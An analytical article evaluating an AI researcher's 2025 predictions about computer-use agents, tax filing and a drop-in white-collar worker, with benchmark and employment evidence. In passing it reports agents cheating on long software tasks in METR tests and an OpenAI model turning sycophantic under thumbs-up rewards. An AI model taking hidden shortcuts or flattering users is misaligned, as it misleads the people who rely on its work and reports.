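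One prediction concerns operating TurboTax and the other concerns getting the tax right. An agent could fill in every box on the screen and still wrongly claim a holiday as a business trip. Testing the first prediction requires running an agent on TurboTax itself, and testing the second requires comparing finished returns with correct ones. A model that calculates tax correctly from a tidy list of figures would pass only part of the second test, because it would not have had to find the receipts or judge what they were for.

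Patel then moved the date to the end of 2026 and asked whether a model would reliably do taxes by then. Douglas answered a narrower question, saying that a model would "absolutely" be able to fill out receipts for company expense reports reliably. This is his firmest prediction for that date, and the deadline is still a few weeks away. He still said that doing a complete tax return depended on whether someone cared enough to train a model to interpret the tax code. That condition means the prediction cannot fail, because if agents still cannot do taxes in January, he can say that nobody cared enough.

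The same applies to his remark that an agent could learn to search a person's email for such records if someone worked on the problem for one month. This is a claim about the effort needed, so it can be proved wrong only if a laboratory makes that effort and fails.

In Patel's last example, a good assistant unsure about an Airbnb booking would ask whether the client had been working there or on holiday. Douglas expected agents to be able to flag such uncertainty by the end of 2026, but warned that doing it all the time would be "somewhat tricky". The cheating that METR found on long software tasks is discouraging, because a person relying on an agent needs to know when it has taken a shortcut. But it does not measure how often agents ask the right question about a receipt, and this prediction also remains open.

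### The test for longer timelines

Douglas said he would lengthen his timelines if even weakly robust computer-use agents had not arrived by May 2026, unless software had advanced rapidly in the meantime.

AI did race ahead in software, with the leading 50% time horizon among generally available models growing about sixfold on METR's software tasks between May 2025 and May 2026. Poor computer use would therefore not have forced him to change his mind. The progress in software gives no reason to think the test was triggered, but it made the test much less likely to show he was wrong.

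| Prediction | Due | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does many of his own software tasks | About March 2026 | Met | Public models handled tasks of over an hour at 80% |
| AI dramatically speeds up his work and AI progress | About March 2026 | Late | The best evidence of a doubled pace is from October 2026 |
| Much stronger evidence of long-running agents | End of 2025 | Met | The leading 50% horizon roughly tripled in seven months |
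| A couple of hours of competent, independent work | December 2025 to May 2026 | Met | One restricted model reached 3.1 hours at 80%, on well-specified tasks |
| Close to a junior engineer's day of work | December 2025 to May 2026 | Partly met | Possible at 50% but not at 80% |
| Three sequential effects in Photoshop | May 2026 | Open | Requires a dated trial on the screen |
| Flight booking "totally solved" | May 2026 | Open | Requires a failure rate over many bookings |
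| Clicking through TurboTax | May 2026 | Open | Requires a trial in the program itself |
| No highly trustworthy autonomous tax return | May 2026 | Open | Requires checks of complete returns |
| Reliable company expense receipts | End of 2026 | Open | The date has not passed |
| Flagging its own uncertainty | End of 2026 | Open | The date has not passed |
| A full tax return | End of 2026 | Too conditional to fail | Depends on whether "someone cares about it" |

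## The forecast of a drop-in office worker between 2027 and 2030

Douglas made his best-known forecast late in the May 2025 interview, while discussing how countries should prepare for AGI. He told Patel that, at the very least, the world would get "a drop-in white collar worker at some point in the next five years". He thought it "very likely in two", or by May 2027, and "almost overdetermined in five", or by May 2030. He did not define "drop-in white collar worker", but the phrase closely resembles Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker.

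Douglas gave no percentages for these dates. If "very likely" means about 80%, he left a one-in-five chance that no such system would exist by the end of May 2027, so a miss then would count only modestly against him, and much less than a miss in 2030.

### A misplaced hyphen

*Anthropic researchers predict a ‘pretty terrible decade’ for humans* (Nolan, 2025), Fortune's report on the interview, changed "a drop-in white collar worker" to "a drop in white-collar workers". This turned Douglas's prediction of a new kind of AI system into a prediction that fewer people would do office work. Either could happen without the other, because a recession can reduce office employment without AI, and a capable AI worker can exist for years before many companies use it.

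The headline also left out that Douglas's "pretty terrible decade" referred to a scenario in which AI takes over office work before it brings new medicines or capable robots. Bricken had raised this scenario through Moravec's paradox, the observation that many physical skills are harder for machines than the intellectual work people admire. In the extreme case, people would do manual tasks while an AI directed them through cameras and earphones. Douglas thought the paradox was "a little bit fake", because robots lag mainly for lack of recorded human movement to learn from. He wanted governments to find out whether the world was heading for this scenario, share the proceeds of automation widely, and invest in robotics and biology to shorten it. Patel thought the average person might do better than Douglas feared, since physical labour would become more valuable alongside cheap AI.

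Douglas was clearly worried about job losses, as Fortune reported, but the forecast he gave dates for was about what AI would be able to do.

### The version on Redpoint's podcast

At about the same time, Douglas appeared on a podcast from the investment firm Redpoint. According to a machine-generated summary on tubegraph, he expected models that could automate any white-collar job by 2027 or 2028, or by the end of the decade, and "drop-in remote worker" models by 2027. In a second tubegraph summary, "near guaranteed" describes the whole range of dates. If he meant it only for the end of the decade, the forecast matches what he told Patel. The summaries are too rough to show which he meant, since the first has him predicting in 2025 what coding agents would do by the end of 2024.

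"Any white-collar job" is also a stronger claim than "a drop-in white collar worker", since a system might replace a bookkeeper but not a trial lawyer.

On the same podcast, Douglas discussed *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI overtakes the best human researchers during 2027. According to the first tubegraph summary, he called it very plausible, perhaps a 20th-percentile case, and put his own timeline about a year later. These remarks imply that he saw about a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast, and that his central estimate was only about a year behind the scenario.

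### Would existing methods be enough?

Douglas and Bricken thought office work would be automated even if AI research stopped producing better algorithms. They argued that current training methods can teach a model any office task, given enough of the right data, and that salaries are large enough to make it profitable for companies to collect that data one job at a time. Bricken concluded that white-collar tasks should be automated within five years, "even if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas agreed, though he did not expect progress to stall.

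This argument supports only the five-year date. Nolan's article combined the two dates, reporting that Douglas expected the change in two to five years even if progress stalled.

The claim about training methods rests largely on evidence from software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Douglas expected the methods to work in other fields too, because earlier language models had become more general as they grew. At the size of GPT-2, a model did well mainly on tasks it had been specially trained for. By GPT-4, one model trained on a wide range of text beat smaller specialised models across many tasks. He thought reinforcement learning was at the GPT-2 stage and would generalise in the same way with more compute and more varied tasks.

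He conceded that there was no evidence that models could learn from as few examples as people do. Bricken thought size might explain part of the gap. He compared a model with 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, to a human brain with 30 to 300 trillion synapses, and noted that larger models need fewer demonstrations. He acknowledged that a parameter is not a synapse, so the comparison does not show how large a model would have to be to match people.

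Ege Erdil was much more doubtful about existing methods. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu argued that roughly ten years and nine or ten tenfold increases in compute had produced only a few major new abilities. They said an AI remote worker would need several more, including the ability to stay coherent over long projects. They saw room for only three or four further tenfold increases before growth slowed. Erdil expected full automation of remote work around 2045. The argument depends on how one counts abilities. If long-term coherence comes from training on longer tasks, as Douglas expected, it may not need its own large increase in compute.

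### Collecting the data

Patel asked what the right data would be and suggested screen recordings of every white-collar worker. Douglas said a model trained on "every screen in America" could begin reinforcement learning from a much better starting point. It would already be able to do the ordinary steps of office work and could attempt long projects with results that are easy to judge, such as whether a website works and whether people like it. A model that had to be rewarded every few words would learn far more slowly.

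Long projects pose a different problem, because the model must do more work before it gets feedback on whether it has succeeded. Bricken replied that people break hard tasks down and practise the difficult parts, and that models could do the same. Douglas added that some fields would still move slowly. A biology experiment has to wait for cells to grow, however many copies of the model are available.

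Earlier in the interview, Patel had asked whether companies would need to spend a decade building a special training environment for every skill. Douglas described a trade-off between paying people to design detailed lessons and paying for compute so that the model could find its own way to a distant reward. AI companies were then spending far more on compute. Patel found this odd because a company that teaches a model a skill once can use that skill in every copy of the model, whereas a human teacher has to start again with each student.

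His point supports the economic case for automation, at least for large occupations. Suppose 100,000 people do similar work for $80,000 a year each, or $8 billion in total. If an AI system costs a tenth as much to run, a company that spends $500 million on training data recovers the money in under a month. For a specialised job held by 500 people at the same salary, recovering it takes about 14 years.

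Paying people to supervise AI would reduce employers' savings until it needed checking less often. According to the first tubegraph summary, Douglas said that people's capacity to manage AI would initially limit its economic effect, because someone has to verify the output. He expected the interval between checks to lengthen from seconds to minutes and eventually to hours.

### Learning on the job

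The cost calculation assumes that 100,000 people do the same job. But much of what makes an employee useful is specific to one workplace, such as which client dislikes phone calls, how the manager wants a report laid out, and what went wrong last time. Nobody can collect this knowledge in advance and sell it to every employer. Employees learn it on the job, and a deployed model's ability to do the same is called continual learning.

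Patel made this his main objection. He told Douglas that human employees do not improve by having their instructions rewritten, and that a model may become quite good at a task during a long session but loses everything it learned when the session ends. Bricken asked whether Patel was giving his models enough context and tools. Douglas said that a feedback loop built for Patel's podcast would make the models "incredible" at whatever Patel wanted, but admitted that customers had no way to create one.

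They had text-based memory, in which the model writes notes about a user's preferences and the system adds those notes to later prompts. Douglas considered it an open question whether a capable model with good notes would be enough, or whether developers would also have to update the model's weights for each user.

Updating the weights from everyday use is hard because users give misleading signals. Ideally, a user would say "No, not like that" and the system would train on the correction. But Douglas noted that a thumbs-up can be a terrible reward, and cited an OpenAI model that had become sycophantic. When Claude wrote code that was about 90% right, he sometimes closed the suggestion and copied out the parts he wanted. A system that treated this as a rejection would learn to avoid nearly correct work.

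Douglas said that learning shared across every copy of a model would matter even if models learned a thousand times less efficiently than people. If a person needs a year to learn a job, such a model would need a thousand years of experience, which 10,000 copies could gather in about five weeks. This works for knowledge common to many workplaces but helps much less with the preferences of a single employer, who may also refuse to let an AI company pool its records.

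Patel answered the argument about stalled progress in a June 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*. He guessed that if progress stopped then, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He compared text-based memory to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next, who still couldn't play. AI could already tidy his interview transcripts, but he hired a person because a person would learn what he liked. He gave about even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people by 2032.

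The two sides disagree most about how much of a job is common to everyone who does it. Douglas's argument is convincing for work that is widespread, well documented and easy to check. For other work, it holds only if text-based memory becomes much better or continual learning is solved. Solving continual learning would be the kind of algorithmic progress that Douglas argues is unnecessary.

### Whether his dates moved

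In May 2025 Douglas expected learning on the job to "start to happen over the next year or two", and thought the obstacles were more social than technical. Around the turn of 2026 he said on the podcast No Priors that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction*, an AI-written blog post about his appearance. He also expected other knowledge workers to go through in 2026 what software engineers had gone through in 2025, when they went from writing most of their code by hand to writing very little of it that way.

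The continual-learning prediction has a few weeks left, and people can disagree about what counts as "satisfying". Patel (2026) argued on November 24, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, that models still lack basic learning capabilities and that this limits their productivity. He called it "totally wrong" to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

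In the August 2026 interview with Joe Lonsdale, which 虎嗅网 published in Chinese translation, Douglas said he could give a model one or even two days of work and have it move a project forward as a junior team member would. He said several models were working for him as he spoke, whereas eighteen months earlier he had written nearly all his code line by line. This is close to a drop-in worker for one kind of job, but Douglas is an expert at a leading AI company who knows how to divide up the work and judge the results.

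The same translation contains a forecast that in the next few years models will probably match or surpass all humans at anything done on a computer. The translation does not show whether Douglas or Marwell said this, so it can't be counted as a new date from Douglas. "The next few years" would also be a poor measure, because the deadline moves forward each time someone repeats the phrase.

| When Douglas spoke | What he expected | When |
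|---|---|---|
| May 2025, to Patel | A drop-in white-collar worker | Very likely by May 2027, almost certainly by May 2030 |
| About May 2025, on Redpoint's podcast | Models able to automate any white-collar job | 2027 or 2028, or by the end of the decade |
| Around the turn of 2026, on No Priors | Continual learning solved; disruption spreading to other knowledge work | During 2026 |
| August 2026, to Lonsdale | Models already doing a day or two of his work | No new date clearly attributed to him |

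None of these statements changes the 2027 and 2030 dates. The predictions for 2026 fit 2027 better than 2030, because a system that learned on the job in 2026 would remove the main objection to a drop-in worker a year later.

### Patel changes his mind

Patel's forecast moved much further than Douglas's. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and finds 2027 plausible.

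This brings Patel's dates close to Douglas's, but for a different reason. Patel expects automated AI research to compress a lot of progress into a single year, and that progress could include the learning abilities that models now lack. Douglas and Bricken had argued that office work would be automated even without it. Patel's new view therefore supports the forecast but doesn't weaken his objection to their argument. That argument may never be tested, because AI research did not stall after May 2025, and a drop-in worker that arrives in 2027 will be the product of newer methods as well as more data.

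Erdil had also shortened his timelines by November 2026, but his 2040 median for full automation and his 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 are forecasts of different events from Douglas's. An AI could replace an ordinary office worker without surpassing every human expert, and full automation covers far more than office jobs. Patel reports that Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Beating any Steam game would be striking evidence on the learning question, because a model would have to cope with thousands of unfamiliar programs. Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, expects superintelligence in 2027.

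### Tasks, projects and jobs

Douglas told Patel that governments should build something like SWE-bench for every form of white-collar work and track the results. Two research groups published tests of roughly this kind within months.

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A model receives instructions and reference files and produces a piece of work such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing plan. Experts compare this work with a professional's version without knowing which is which. In the first results, they rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's on 47.6% of tasks. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

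Results were very different on the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, game development and video animation. Half took a person more than 11 hours, and the median price was $200. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this result is a baseline rather than a measure of what AI can do at the end of 2026.

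The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests use different kinds of work. A GDPval task is clearly specified, and someone has already decided that it needs doing. A freelance project can require many files in several formats, and one broken file may make the whole delivery useless. The freelance sample is also heavily weighted towards design and multimedia work, which most office workers never do, so the 2.5% figure is not an estimate of the share of office work that AI could take over. Both tests leave out much of what an employee does. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require teamwork or continuing contact with a client, and neither test measures whether the AI would be better at the job after six months.

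Employment figures are a less direct test of Douglas's forecast. Nolan reported in June 2025 that job postings had fallen steeply in fields such as IT and data analysis. Shopify and Duolingo were cutting back hiring for roles AI could handle, while the payments company Klarna had scaled back some of its AI use because of concerns about quality.

A fall in office employment would not prove that a drop-in worker existed, even if AI caused the fall. Employers can stop recruiting because existing staff get more done with AI, or because they expect AI to improve.
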